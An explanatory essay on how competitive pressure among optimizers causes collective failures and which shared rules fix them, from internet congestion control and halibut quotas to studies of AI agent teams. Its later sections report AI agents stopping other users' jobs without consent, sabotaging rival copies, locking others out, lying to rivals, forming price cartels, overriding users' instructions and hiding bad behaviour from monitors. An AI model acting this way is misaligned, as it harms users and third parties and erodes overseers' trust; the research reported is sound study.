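Critch tells several versions of a story in which companies adopt AI software that gradually replaces their staff, and companies that hold back fall behind. The automated companies trade with one another ever faster, and people enjoy cheap goods while losing track of what the companies are doing. Eventually the companies use up farmland, water and oxygen that people need to survive. The software replaces managers first in one version and engineers first in another, but the ending is the same. Critch concludes that competitive pressure drives the process no matter which company takes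 each step, so correcting or shutting down particular systems may not stop it. He still considers work on individual systems valuable, and arguably necessary, alongside work on reducing that pressure.

In the discussion that followed, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano objected that the companies in the story are already misaligned with their owners. He asked why an automated chief executive that could see its decisions were leading to a catastrophe wouldn't tell the board. Critch replied that the board would have told it to check in less often, because the meetings made the company slower than its rivals, and that every board would wish the others would stop giving that instruction. Christiano answered that a system that keeps its owners content from day to day while drifting away from what they really want is a central example of misalignment.

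The disagreement is partly about words. Critch treats alignment as a matter of degree and accepts that his companies are imperfectly aligned, so his story is weak evidence about what fully aligned systems would do. But his general claim doesn't depend on the story, because Sourbut and colleagues' proof shows that agents can share their principals' preferences exactly and still reach nearly the worst possible outcome. An honest warning wouldn't always help. If each board does better by skipping the meetings whatever the others do, the boards are in Bill and Rose's position, and knowing the outcome doesn't change their choice.

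Christiano also argues that protecting human interests would cost a company very little, so a company that did it would lose ground to competitors only slowly. He estimated that someone who saves 95% of their income when the average is 99% would lose about half their share of the world's wealth by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold. If wealth grows in proportion to the share of income saved, the loss is just under a third. This is a good reply if companies compete by steadily reinvesting, but it is less reassuring if they compete in races like those in stock trading, where a trader who is a few millionths of a second late gets nothing.

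Another commenter argued that a handful of governments could force companies to slow down, and that aligned AI advisers would warn them in time. Critch agreed that the competitors need to strike a bargain to get out of the race, but thought researchers should work more on making such bargains possible. Christiano expected aligned systems to help negotiate agreements for their principals. Neither expected companies to escape a harmful race just by each following its own metric more faithfully.

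In August 2026, Anthropic took a position closer to Critch's, stating that coordination doesn't naturally emerge from greater intelligence or individual alignment. Some of its evidence is open to Christiano's objection. The copies that had to rewrite the same program often sabotaged one another with malicious software, which is bad behaviour even when each agent is judged on its own. A better individual model may also have helped, since 98% of the runs with Mythos 5 ended in a truce. The agents that flooded the job queue are better evidence for Anthropic's position, because each was trying to get its principal's work done, and an agent that polled less would only have lost its place to another.

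## Which shared rules have fixed such failures?

A *shared rule* is a limit, price, protocol, priority order or sanction that applies to all the optimizers. With such a rule, an agent in the job queue can poll less without losing its place, as long as the others obey it too. Each kind of rule changes something different and suits a different failure.

| What the rule changes | Examples | Failure it suits |
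|---|---|---|
| Payoffs | charges, fines | each party gains by an action that costs the others more, as with Bill and Rose |
| Available actions | quotas, capacity limits | a stock that may not recover, or a race that rewards speed |
| Information | published schedules, priority orders | crowding among parties who would happily make way, as with the two vans |
| Commitment | contracts, enforceable promises | a stag hunt, where each party would cooperate if sure of the rest |

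Charges and limits can produce the same result if the regulator knows how people will respond, but the economist Martin Weitzman showed in 1974 that the choice between them matters when the regulator doesn't know. Suppose a city wants half of Pigou's drivers on the narrow road but sets the charge too low, so 60% take it. The average trip then lasts 45.6 minutes instead of 45, which hardly matters, and the drivers in the greatest hurry still get the fast road. Now suppose a charge also leaves use 20% above the target for the four users whose stock grows by at most 10 units a round. They take 12 units a round and eventually empty the stock. A limit on the total is safer there, even if it is sometimes stricter than necessary.

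Information costs little to enforce when nobody gains by ignoring it. The two vans would need no threat of a fine.

Attaching a condition to a promise can make it safer. Suppose 20 households share a road that needs £1,000 of repairs, and the repair is worth £80 to each. Nobody wants to pay £50 towards work that may never happen, but a pledge that binds only once all 20 have signed removes that risk. The pledge works less well if 15 signatures are enough, at £67 each, because every household would then rather be one of the five that don't pay.

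### Congestion control on the internet

Computers send data over the internet in small packets, and the receiver acknowledges each one. If no acknowledgement arrives within a set time, the sender treats the packet as lost and sends it again. This is sensible for one sender on a quiet network, but on a busy network packets wait in queues, and a sender may send a second copy while the first is still on its way. The copies lengthen the queues, which leads senders to send even more copies.

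In October 1986 this brought parts of the network almost to a halt. Data throughput between two sites in Berkeley, 400 yards apart, fell from 32,000 bits a second to 40, as Jacobson (1988) recounts in *Congestion Avoidance and Control*. Van Jacobson and Michael Karels traced much of the trouble to the senders' own software and changed how it behaved:

1. The sender bases its waiting time on how much recent delivery times have varied, as well as on their average. It waits longer after each repeated failure.
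2. A new connection starts with one packet in transit and adds another for each acknowledgement, so the number doubles with every round trip.
3. The sender treats a lost packet as a sign of congestion. It restarts from one packet, climbs quickly to half the number that was in transit when the loss happened, and slows down from there.
4. Above that level, it adds only about one packet per round trip until the next loss.

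Halving after a loss and adding slowly afterwards also tends to even out the senders' shares, even if they don't know about each other. Suppose two senders share a link that can carry 100 packets per round trip, and one has 80 in transit while the other has 20. After a loss, they halve to 40 and 10. Each then adds one packet at a time until the link is full again, at 65 and 35. The next loss leads to 57.5 and 42.5. The gap halves each time, provided both senders detect the losses and have equally long round trips.

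Jacobson tested the last two steps with four senders on one link that could carry 25 kilobytes a second:

| | Without congestion avoidance | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated packets | 4,000 of 11,000 | 89 of 8,281 |
| Speed of each sender (kB/s) | 8, 5, 5 and 0.5 | 8, 8, 4.5 and 4.5 |
| Total useful speed (kB/s) | 18.5 | 25 |

The remaining inequality came from differences in the receivers' software.

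Senders adopted the protocol even though nobody could force them to, partly because some of the changes helped whoever made them. In another of Jacobson's tests, a single old-style sender used only 35% of the capacity available to it, because it sent almost everything at least twice. Starting slowly more than doubled its speed. The old behaviour was partly a mistake that each sender could correct without the agreement of others.

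Halving after a loss is different, because a sender that ignores losses while the others back off gets a bigger share. But the new code went into Berkeley's version of Unix, so a few programmers made the choice for everyone who installed it, and a user who wanted to cheat would have had to alter the system. Jacobson didn't want to rely on this forever. He argued that senders can keep the total within capacity but can't ensure that they share it fairly, and he proposed that the machines connecting networks should drop most packets from any sender that takes too much.

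ESnet's *Unjamming the Information Superhighway and saving the Internet* describes the solution as still in use, though engineers have changed it a good deal. One weakness is that a sender waiting for a loss fills the queue before it slows down, which delays everyone's traffic. Systems Approach's *How Congestion Control Saved the Internet* credits a 1994 design called TCP Vegas with starting a line of protocols that also respond to rising delay. However, a sender that slows down early loses ground to one that waits for a loss. Some later designs can instead take more than their share. In 2019 Ranysha Ware and co-authors found that one connection using the first version of Google's BBR protocol could take about 40% of a link shared with 16 ordinary connections.

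### Kelly's congestion prices

Jacobson chose his rules mostly by engineering judgement. In *Rate control in communication networks* (1998), Kelly, Maulloo and Tan proved that a more general version of those rules leads to a group optimum.

In their model, each link charges a price per unit of traffic, and the price rises as the link gets busier. Sender r transmits at rate xᵣ and has a budget of wᵣ per second. If Pᵣ is the sum of the prices along its path, its bill is xᵣPᵣ, and it changes its rate in proportion to

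wᵣ − xᵣPᵣ.

Each sender therefore speeds up while its bill is below budget and slows down when the bill is above. The proof uses a single number, the sum of wᵣ · log xᵣ over all senders minus a penalty that grows with the load on each link. Every adjustment raises this number until it reaches its maximum, where the rates stop changing. Rosenthal's sum for drivers works similarly, but here the number also measures the group outcome, so the senders can't settle on a bad arrangement.

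The logarithm determines how capacity is divided. Suppose two links in a row can each carry 12 units. One sender uses both links, two others each use a different one, and all three have a budget of 1. If each link charges 1/8 per unit, the one-link senders transmit 8 units each, and the two-link sender, who pays twice, transmits 4. Both links are then full. Kelly and colleagues call this kind of allocation proportionally fair. Shutting out the two-link sender would raise total traffic from 20 units to 24, but under the logarithm, a rate near zero is a very large loss.

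The price doesn't have to involve money, because a mark on a packet can carry the same information. But the proof assumes that senders respond to prices as instructed. Ramesh Johari and John Tsitsiklis showed in 2004 that if senders anticipate how their own bids move the price, the network can lose up to a quarter of its potential value.

A charge like this is hard to classify as either a shared rule or a better metric. Each sender follows its own metric, minus a price for the congestion it causes, just as considerate drivers count the delay to others. But the links calculate that price from everybody's traffic, and the scheme works only if all the senders respond to it. A driver who has to pay a toll still takes the cheapest route, but can't choose to ignore the delay to others, as a driver who counts it voluntarily can.

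### The halibut derby

A shared limit on the total catch protected the Pacific halibut stock but intensified the race to catch it. A joint commission of the United States and Canada set the limit, and the authorities closed the season once the fleet reached it. Each boat's share then depended on how fast it could fish, as in Tullock's contest, so owners bought bigger boats and more gear. In British Columbia, the season shrank from 65 days in 1980 to six in 1990. By the early 1990s, crews off much of Alaska caught the year's halibut in one or two openings of about 24 hours each.

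These openings became known as derbies. Crews went out in dangerous weather because they couldn't afford to miss a day, and they abandoned lines they had no time to haul in. Most of the catch reached port at once, so processors froze much of it instead of selling it fresh at a higher price.

British Columbia introduced individual quotas for halibut in 1991, and Alaska did so in 1995. Under these quotas, also called *catch shares*, each holder owns a fixed percentage of the total catch limit and can fish it at any time in the season, so a faster boat no longer gets more fish. The season soon lasted about eight months in both places, and in British Columbia the proportion of halibut sold fresh rose from under half to over 90%.

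One fishery may not be typical. *Catch shares slow the race to fish* (Birkenbach, Kaczan and Smith, 2017) compared 39 US fisheries, before and after they adopted catch shares, with similar fisheries that had not. Seasons became longer on average. Some fisheries where crews caught several species were exceptions, because some crews fished faster for the less valuable species to leave more time for the rest.

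It is harder to show that catch shares protect fish. In *Can Catch Shares Prevent Fisheries Collapse?* (2008), Christopher Costello, Steven Gaines and John Lynham examined more than 11,000 fisheries worldwide, 121 of which had individual quotas. They counted a fishery as collapsed if its catch had fallen below a tenth of its highest recorded level. By 2003, collapse was about half as common among the fisheries with quotas as among those without.

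Costello and his colleagues also compared fisheries in the same ecosystems and followed individual fisheries over time, because governments might have introduced quotas mainly where fisheries were already healthy or well run. The advantage of quotas remained, which answers much of that objection, though catches are only a rough guide to how many fish are left. Timothy Essington found in 2010 that North American fisheries with catch shares varied less from year to year, but found no clear increase in their average fish populations. That fits the halibut case, where the limit on the total catch protected the stock and the individual shares ended the race.

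The new problem was who owned the quota. Alaska gave it to people who had owned or leased boats, based on their best five years of catches between 1984 and 1990. Crew members who had done much of the fishing got none, and anyone who wanted to start later had to buy in. Courtney Carothers and colleagues found in 2010 that residents of Alaska's small fishing communities had been especially likely to sell their quota. A 2009 paper by Evelyn Pinkerton and Danielle Edwards reported that crews who leased quota in British Columbia often paid its owners around 70% of what the fish were worth. Bruce Turris, a fisheries consultant, disputed their analysis, but in the system he defended, many people still pay for access that others received free.

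Alaska caps how much fishing quota one person can hold and requires most later buyers to be on board when the fish are caught. These limits slow the concentration of ownership, but they also prevent some trades that both sides would like to make.

### New York's congestion charge

New York took about 70 years to adopt Pigou's remedy. In the 1950s, the economist William Vickrey proposed charging drivers in Manhattan. Congress blocked one plan in 1977, the city withdrew another in 1987 and a third failed in the state assembly in 2008 (Cook, Kreidieh and colleagues, *The Network-Wide Effects of Congestion Pricing*, 2026). The state authorised the current scheme in 2019, paused it in June 2024 and revived it that November with a charge of $9 instead of $15.

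Since 5 January 2025, drivers of most cars have paid $9 a day to enter Manhattan south of 60th Street at peak times and $2.25 at other times. Passengers pay $0.75 per taxi trip and $1.50 per ride-hail trip. The charge is a crude version of Pigou's because it doesn't depend on how much delay a driver causes, so a driver who has paid can circle all day at no extra charge.

The Metropolitan Transportation Authority, which runs the scheme, published its first-year results in *ICYMI* (2026). *Twenty months of the toll* (2026), from the independent site SparkyData, analyzes the authority's vehicle counts up to September 2026. Cook and colleagues, several of whom work at Google, used Google Maps data and a comparison with other large US cities to estimate what would have happened without the charge.

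| Measure | Compared with | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles entering in 2025 (MTA) | estimate from earlier counts | −11% |
| Weekday speed in the zone in 2025 (MTA) | 2024 | +4% |
| Average speed in the zone (Cook and colleagues) | estimate without the charge | +11% |
| Weekday entries, March to mid-September 2026 (SparkyData) | same period of 2025 | −3.4% |

The two speed figures can both be right. Taken at face value, they imply that traffic in the zone would have slowed by about 6% without the charge, though they cover different vehicles and hours. A third measure, the city's indicator of yellow taxi speed, fell to 6.5 miles an hour, the lowest in its open records, according to SparkyData. The number of vehicles entering central Manhattan had already fallen by about a quarter since the late 1990s, yet taxis slowed through the 2010s, so counting entries isn't enough to measure congestion.

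Cook and colleagues' estimate seems the most informative, because only they tried to separate the effect of the charge from everything else that changed. The gain in speed fell from 15% in the first four months to about 10% after that, perhaps because some drivers came back once they noticed that the roads were clearer.

Cook and colleagues found little sign that drivers clogged the roads just outside the zone instead, as critics had expected. Speeds rose by 6.4% on the roads whose traffic was mostly bound for the zone, and trips that never entered it became 0.4–1.9% faster. The gain on each trip outside the zone is tiny, but there are so many of these trips that they account for most of the total benefit to drivers. Most of the New York drivers who gained therefore didn't pay the charge, whereas in Pigou's example a charge in real money left drivers no better off unless the collector gave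 it back.

The money goes mainly to public transport. The scheme raised more than $550 million after costs in its first year, and the MTA says this supports $15 billion of projects.

The evidence that the charge made the air cleaner is much weaker. The MTA cited a Cornell University study that found a 22% fall in fine-particle pollution. In August 2026 the city's health department compared levels of several pollutants with estimates of what they would have been without the charge, and found almost no significant differences (Spangler 2026, *congestion pricing in Manhattan did not significantly improve air quality*). Cook and colleagues found no detectable effect either. Traffic produces only about 14% of the city's fine-particle emissions, so an 11% cut in vehicles entering one part of the city should not make a large difference.

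The mix of traffic has also changed. In the 2026 comparison, SparkyData found 7% fewer cars, pickups and vans but 2% more taxis and for-hire vehicles, which already made up over a third of weekday entries. A passenger pays much less in a ride-hail car than by driving in, although a ride-hail car carrying ten passengers brings in $15 in total. The distance driven inside the zone fell by 7.1% in the first year, but the number of vehicles entering fell by more, so each vehicle drove about 4% further on average. A charge per mile or per minute would address this more directly.

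The scheme's biggest risk may be legal. A federal judge ruled in March 2026 that the Trump administration could not end it, and the administration appealed in June. *Feds Characterize Trump As Mercurial King* (Colon, 2026) reports that the administration's lawyers now argue that a federal agency can reconsider and revoke an earlier approval. In July, an appeals court rejected two suburban counties' separate claim that the charge was discriminatory (Law360, *2nd Circ. Rejects Bid To End NYC's Congestion Pricing*).

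### Rules that users make for themselves

Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist, spent much of her career documenting how people can save a shared resource by writing and enforcing the rules themselves. Economists had long thought that only government control or private property could do this. New York's government-imposed charge is an example of the first, and halibut quotas, which limit access to fish, come close to the second.

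One of her examples is an inshore fishery at Alanya in Turkey, where about a hundred fishers had fought over the best places to set their nets. After a decade of trial and error, they agreed on a system. Each September they list the eligible fishers and the fishing spots, and draw lots for who starts where. Each boat moves one spot east every day until January, then one spot west every day after that, so everyone gets a turn at the best spots. Enforcement takes almost no effort, because anyone who takes the wrong spot will meet the person whose turn it is. The same kind of schedule, with a fair way to decide who goes first, would have helped the two vans.

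In *Governing the Commons* (1990), Ostrom compared long-lasting arrangements with ones that had failed and identified eight conditions that the lasting ones tended to meet:

- It is clear who may use the resource and where it ends.
- The rules suit local conditions, and those who benefit more also contribute more.
- Most of the people affected by the rules can take part in changing them.
- Monitors watch the resource and its users, and either answer to the users or are users themselves.
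- Penalties start small and grow with repeated or serious offences.
- Users have a cheap, quick way to settle disputes.
- The government lets them make their own rules.
- Where the resource is part of a larger system, local groups fit into larger bodies that handle what no single group can.

These conditions make cooperation less risky. A fisher who can see that others are keeping to the rules has less reason to break them first, and a small penalty for a first offence lets someone who made a mistake resume cooperating.

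Michael Cox, Gwen Arnold and Sergio Villamayor Tomás reviewed 91 later studies in 2010 and found that the evidence mostly supported Ostrom's eight conditions. They split three of the conditions in two, for example by separating clear rules about who may use a resource from clear boundaries around the resource itself. In 2011, Nicolás Gutiérrez, Ray Hilborn and Omar Defeo studied 130 fisheries that users and governments managed together, and found that strong local leadership was the best predictor of success. Leadership isn't one of Ostrom's conditions, so her list probably leaves out something important.

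Neither study can rule out that the communities that built good institutions were the ones that already got along well. Experiments help address this. Ostrom's Nobel lecture, *Beyond Markets and States* (2009), reports that just letting people talk reduced overuse of a shared resource, even though their promises weren't binding. In experiments she published with James Walker and Roy Gardner in 1992, groups that talked and then chose their own system of fines earned about 90% of the possible total. Groups that could fine one another but not talk spent much of what they gained on punishment.

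Ostrom said in her lecture that large studies of irrigation in Nepal and forests around the world challenge the assumption that governments always do better than users, but she did not conclude that users always do better. Her conditions are also hard to meet on a city's roads, where a driver rarely encounters the same people twice and can't tell who is breaking an agreement.

### How shared rules fail

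A rule that limits one thing often moves the competition to another. When Mexico City banned each car from the road for one weekday each week, chosen by the last digit of its number plate, some households bought a second car. The economist Lucas Davis found in 2008 that the ban had increased the number of vehicles in the city and had not improved air quality. The halibut season also had this problem, because it limited days at sea but not the size of the boats.

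Internet congestion control has a similar loophole, since it limits the sending rate of each connection but not the number of connections a user can open. If ten users share a link with one connection each, each user gets about a tenth of the capacity. If one user opens six connections, that user gets about six of the 15 shares, or 40%, without breaking the protocol. Web browsers have long opened several connections at once to load pages faster.

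Enforcement can cost more than the rule is worth. A fine of just over 1 stops Bill from keeping his cap only if he is certain to pay it. If an inspector catches one in ten people who keep their caps, the fine has to be over 10. If inspecting Bill and Rose costs more than 2, it uses up everything they gain by swapping caps. Under a quota, a crew can throw small fish back dead to save its allowance for larger ones that sell for more. Nobody on shore can see this, so British Columbia requires cameras or observers on its halibut boats.

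People who do well under the present arrangement usually have a say in the new one. Basing fishing quotas on past catches wins over the boat owners who could block the change, but it rewards those who raced hardest to catch fish. Other owners who expect quotas soon also have a reason to race harder. Stock exchanges that sell faster access to trading have little reason to adopt batch auctions, however much investors would gain.

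A well-designed rule can still fail if the catch limit it enforces is too high. From the early 1980s, Canada divided the offshore catch of northern cod near Newfoundland among companies, each with its own allocation, so they had little need to race one another. But government scientists had overestimated the stock. When they corrected their estimates in 1989, ministers cut the limit by much less than the scientists advised, partly to protect jobs. The stock collapsed, and in 1992 Canada closed the fishery, putting tens of thousands of people out of work.

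## Do coordinators and shared rules help AI agents?

Researchers can test rules on AI agents more easily than on fishing crews, because they can replay the same situation with a different rule. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) uses 77 scenarios in which several users with no common goal want something from a resource that can't satisfy them all. It compares a single agent acting for every user, called a coordinator, with a team in which each user has their own agent. The team's agents could message one another, except in a variant called the silent team. The paper tested five recent models, though not all of them in every environment.

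### Four shared resources

In one environment, 4 to 16 researchers share an overnight budget of tokens, the small pieces of text that language models produce. In a typical scenario, four researchers have 92 jobs that need 288 million tokens, but the budget is 100 million. Every job starts automatically and takes about 15 hours. If no agent intervenes, the jobs use up the budget in just over five hours, when a typical job is a third done. Unfinished jobs count for nothing. The budget would cover, for example, all 40 jobs for a product-launch review and five of the ten for a research paper. To finish those 45 jobs, the agents have to stop the other 47 early.

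Claude Opus 5 achieved 64% of the best possible value as coordinator, 30% as a team that could talk and 7% as a silent team. As teams grew from four members to sixteen, the share of agents that ever acted fell from 66% to 10% for Claude Sonnet 5 and from 82% to 25% for GPT-5.6-sol. So many agents may have done nothing because stopping their own user's jobs does little for that user unless the other agents also cut back.

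Any agent could also stop another user's jobs. Teams of GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank such jobs without consent four to seven times per run on average, Sonnet 5 teams did so about once every two runs, and Opus 5 teams never did. Runs with this interference usually scored higher than other runs of the same scenario, although the users whose jobs were stopped may have objected.

The second environment is a merge queue, a waiting list for changes to a piece of software. Four users each want a bug fix in a release before a deadline, but the one or two machines that test the fixes can't test them all in time. Teams did fairly well, but they often merged less important fixes first. The more valuable fix went first in 19–49% of the pairs they merged, compared with 97–100% for the coordinators.

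In the third, urgent patients phone a fully booked clinic. An agent succeeds if it books the patient in time and finds a new appointment for anyone it displaces. In half of the scenarios the patient explains everything in one call, and in the rest the information is spread over several calls. In one of the multi-call scenarios, a man who takes the blood thinner warfarin asks to move next week's blood test. An hour later his daughter phones a different agent about her inhaler and mentions that a dentist has put her father on an antibiotic. Under the clinic's rules, that combination of drugs means he needs the test today.

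In the fourth environment, personal assistants arrange a group meal or trip. One user makes a request that affects the others, and the researchers check whether the final order respects it. In one scenario, a man with coeliac disease asks for two gluten-free side dishes so his colleagues can spend more of the budget on their own dinners.

| Environment and measure | Opus 5 coordinator | Opus 5 team | Sonnet 5 coordinator | Sonnet 5 team |
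|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token budget: share of best value | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Merge queue: share of best value | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic, facts in one call: success | 83% | 71% | 89% | 85% |
| Clinic, facts scattered: success | 85% | 70% | 60% | 45% |
| Group orders: request respected | 88% | 44% | 75% | 37% |

The clinic comparison may favour coordinators, because the researchers screened the scenarios to ensure that a Sonnet 5 coordinator could do well in them. But the gap also appears in the environments where they report no such screening.

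### Leads, priority orders, procedures and forced reading

Paliskara and colleagues tried several remedies, and they worked for different reasons.

A *team lead* is an extra agent with no user of its own that directs the others. With the token budget, adding a lead raised the score at every team size, by 13 to 57 percentage points. A lead helped even when it could only give advice. With an added instruction to rank jobs strictly by value, teams of four and eight with a lead beat the coordinator. However, the researchers told every lead to put the budget where it would do the most good and not to aim for equal shares. They told the coordinator only to do its best for everyone, so some of the lead's advantage may come from having a clearer goal.

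Putting one agent in charge didn't always help. In the hardest merge-queue scenario, adding a lead without guidance lowered Opus 5's score from 65% to 38% and Sonnet 5's from 55% to 44%. For group orders, letting only a lead place the order made almost no difference. In Anthropic's fantasy-game test, naming one agent chief executive and telling the rest to take assignments from it didn't improve the games either.

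A stated priority order worked better in the merge queue. In the hardest scenario, the four fixes need 130 minutes on a single test machine and only 105 are available, so the best plan drops the least important fix. When the researchers told Opus 5's agents which fixes mattered most, their score rose from 65% to 97% without a lead. Sonnet 5's agents reached only 67% with the priority order alone, but 95% when a further rule required them to drop the last fix on the list. With that extra rule, Opus 5's agents scored 83%. These tests had only four or five runs per scenario, so some of the differences between models could be due to chance.

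Asking the agents to work out an order themselves was less reliable. When they had a written charter with an instruction to agree on an order early, Opus 5's team reached 81% in that scenario and Sonnet 5's team reached 58%.

In the clinic, the researchers gave every agent the same *fixed procedure*. The most effective version told agents to:

1. look for a routine appointment they could move before offering an urgent patient anything other than a visit that day
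2. act on information about a patient even if it came from someone else's call
3. book the appointment before doing anything else.

The procedure raised Opus 5's team from 70.5% to 95.3%, above its coordinator's 84.3%. Sonnet 5's team rose from 65.3% to 91.8%, while its coordinator scored 74.2%. A good procedure therefore improved these teams more than replacing them with an uninstructed coordinator would have. Because the coordinators never received the procedure, the results don't show that a team is better than a coordinator when both have it.

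The last remedy was *forced reading*. In group orders, some agents placed the order while messages from the others were still unread. The researchers made the ordering system refuse an order until the agent had read its messages, then reran team episodes that had failed. With this check, 73% of Opus 5's reruns and 62% of Sonnet 5's respected the request. Without it, 46% and 30% of reruns did, so luck also matters a good deal.

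### Better instructions or shared rules?

The clinic's procedure was a shared rule because it applied to every agent, but much of it would have helped a patient even if only that patient's agent had followed it. When Opus 5's agents missed a deadline, they had often booked the patient for a later day instead of moving a routine appointment. Sonnet 5's agents more often suggested alternatives such as a waiting list or self-care. These agents were failing their own patients, and better individual instructions could correct that.

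The second instruction differs in that it asks an agent to do extra work for another agent's patient. It seems to have mattered for Sonnet 5, because a similar set of instructions that replaced it with advice to stop searching for open slots raised the team to only 83%. Opus 5's team did about equally well with either set.

Agents also don't always follow rules they know. For group orders, the researchers gave team members written house rules telling them to wait until everyone had ordered and not to change another person's items without asking that person's agent. The share of runs in which agents respected the request rose from 44% to 58% for Opus 5 and from 37% to 61% for Sonnet 5. But when agents changed someone else's items against the request, over 90% of those changes still came before any message from that person's agent. With forced reading, by contrast, the system refuses the order.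 This rule is also easy to enforce because software can check whether an agent has opened a message much more easily than whether it has considered other people's wishes.

### Is the coordinator just better informed?

A coordinator receives every user's request at the start, while a team has to pass the information around. In the clinic, we can estimate how much this matters by comparing scenarios where the facts arrive in one call with scenarios where they are scattered.

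| Model | Coordinator's lead, facts scattered | Coordinator's lead, facts in one call |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-sol | 35.7 points | 4.0 points |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 25.3 points | 0.3 points |
| Sonnet 5 | 14.8 points | 3.5 points |
| Opus 5 | 14.4 points | 12.2 points |
| Qwen3.8-max | 8.4 points | 9.6 points |

Scattered information accounts for most of the gap for three of the models, but very little of it for Opus 5 and Qwen. In 80% of the cases that Opus 5's team failed when facts were scattered, at least one agent had all the relevant facts by the end, but the patient still had no suitable appointment. Messages may even have lowered the team's success rate. On the runs that both kinds of team completed, Opus 5's silent teams, which could still share notes and a calendar, succeeded 81% of the time, compared with 70% for teams that could send messages.

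For group orders, the problem was often that information arrived too late. Across four models, someone had sent the request to the agent placing the order in at least 94% of the runs that ended in an order, but that agent had seen it in time in only 47–67% of those runs. Agents that had seen the request respected it 56–68% of the time, compared with 19–36% for those that hadn't. Even the agents that had seen it respected it less often than Opus 5's coordinator, which did so 88% of the time.

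With the token budget, the teams had lacked an agent that took responsibility for choosing among the jobs. This is the clearest case in which information wasn't the main obstacle. Small teams with a lead beat a coordinator that had all the users' requests from the start, even though the lead began with none and had to ask for them.

Having all the information in one place also reduces privacy, which these scores don't measure. The coordinator that ordered dinner could read every colleague's health notes. People who work for the same company might accept that, but customers of competing companies probably wouldn't. Paliskara and colleagues also point out that a shared workspace won't always have a lead.

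### Contracts, mediators and reputations

In many of those scenarios, an agent could help the group at little loss to its own user. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested harder cases, using the prisoner's dilemma and three related games in which each player gains by letting the others down. The players were six language models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash. Newer models have since overtaken all six. The researchers told each model to maximize its own points and tried every possible pairing or group, which produced over 50,000 decisions.

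Without help, the newer models almost always defected. The researchers then added one of four mechanisms, all of which can make cooperation a Nash equilibrium. Their version of the prisoner's dilemma has the same payoffs as Bill and Rose's caps, so the caps can show how each one works:

- **Repetition.** After each round, the same two players have an 80% chance of playing again, so they play five rounds on average. If both always give, each can expect 10. If Bill keeps his cap in the first round and both keep theirs from then on, he can expect 3 + 4 = 7.
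- **Reputation.** Players meet a new partner each round and can see how that partner behaved before.
- **Mediation.** Players can let a mediator choose for them under a published plan. For example, it might give away both caps if both players delegate, and otherwise keep the cap of anyone who does. Delegating is then never worse for Bill than keeping his cap, and it is better if Rose delegates too.
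- **Contract.** Players can agree on payments that depend on what they do. Suppose a player who keeps a cap after receiving the other's must pay 2. If Rose gives, Bill gets 2 by giving and 1 by keeping. If she keeps, he gets 2 by giving and 1 by keeping, so he should give either way.

The models proposed the mediators and contracts themselves and voted on which to use. The table shows their average payoffs on a scale where 0% means everyone defects and 100% means everyone cooperates. The last column shows the result after a simulation in which users gradually switched to the models that earned the most.

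| Mechanism | Equal mix of models | After users switch |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 2% |
| Reputation, including partners' past partners | 23% | – |
| Reputation, partner's own record only | 32% | – |
| Repetition | 59% | 99% |
| Mediation | 70% | 100% |
| Contract | 80% | 100% |

When there was no mechanism to support cooperation, competition between models made the outcome worse by driving out the more cooperative ones. With repetition, mediation or contracts, it instead drove out models that failed to take advantage of cooperation. This supports using shared rules even when all the agents are selfish. The models' written reasoning mostly justified cooperation as the best way to earn points.

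Reputation was a disappointing way to encourage cooperation. The models cooperated less with a partner who had just cooperated than with one who had no record, and showing them more history also seemed to reduce cooperation. These results weaken the case for using ratings to keep agents honest, although a better way of presenting the record might help.

Contracts raised the total payoff but didn't always divide it evenly. Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning averaged 114%, more than it would have received if everyone had cooperated, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 56%. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes too nice under contracts, a problem that mostly disappeared once the models that occasionally defected had lost ground.

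The experiment also provided enforcement that was certain and free, which agents outside the experiment may lack. Contracts changed the payoffs automatically, so no agent could refuse to pay.

### Agreements at other people's expense

A mechanism that helps players escape a prisoner's dilemma can do harm if they ought to be competing. Suppose three sellers each buy a product for £10 and offer it to 30 customers, who choose the lowest price. If all three charge £14, each sells to ten customers and earns £40. A seller who drops to £13 gets all 30 customers and earns £90, at least until the others respond. A contract to keep the price at £14 would solve this dilemma for the sellers, but it would be price fixing at the customers' expense.

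The sellers in Anthropic's pricing game agreed on minimum prices by round 3 without a formal contract. One agent started the talks in round 1 by writing that a price war would hurt everyone's margins and offering to divide up the market. When they had no private channel, the sellers matched prices using the public listings alone. Published information that would keep two vans from colliding can also help sellers keep their prices up.

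Training can make this more or less likely. Anderson describes a simulated vending-machine business in which Claude models lied to rivals and formed illegal cartels. Anthropic traced this behaviour to training on business tasks and on resisting hostile agents, and it disappeared when the company left that training out of a later model. Anderson warns that training agents to work together may encourage collusion and deference to the group, while training them to compete may encourage conflict. He doubts that adding an AI monitor during training will solve the problem, because models have an incentive to learn to hide bad behaviour as long as it earns high rewards.

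Anthropic's experiment with three copies of an agent rewriting the same program shows both the benefits and the drawbacks of letting agents settle conflicts themselves. None of the copies knew at first that the others existed, and they soon assumed the others were obstructing them on purpose. In most runs with two older models, either one agent locked the others out or the conflict never ended. Mythos 5 agents reached a truce in 98% of runs, but in some of those runs one agent first won by force and then restored the others' access. In many of the truces across the models, the agents explained the conflicting instructions and asked a person to step in.

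Some of Mythos 5's agents settled their dispute with a performance contest, which the Rust agent tried to tilt in its favour. The losing agents dropped their users' instructions without anyone asking those users, who might well have preferred losing a contest to hours of sabotage. The lasting arrangements Ostrom studied usually let the people affected help change the rules, but here the agents made a rule on the users' behalf.

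A lead who ranks requests by value is open to similar manipulation, because each agent can help its user by exaggerating. Paliskara and colleagues found that in more than half of the Claude teams' group-order runs, an agent made a claim about a person that its information didn't support. They relied on an AI judge that nobody had checked against human judgement, and they didn't test deliberate exaggeration.

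Some models are better than others at noticing bad information. Anthropic had an agent make decisions from four partly overlapping reports, one from a source that sometimes lied. As that source lied more often, Mythos 5's accuracy stayed near 85%, while the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62%. A lead agent that can compare overlapping reports could catch some exaggeration, but it may be unable to check a user's private sense of urgency.

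Even a team that works well together may do things its members would not do alone. In *AI Organizations Can Be More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) warn that individually aligned agents can still act in misaligned ways as a group.

### Who would run a market for agents?

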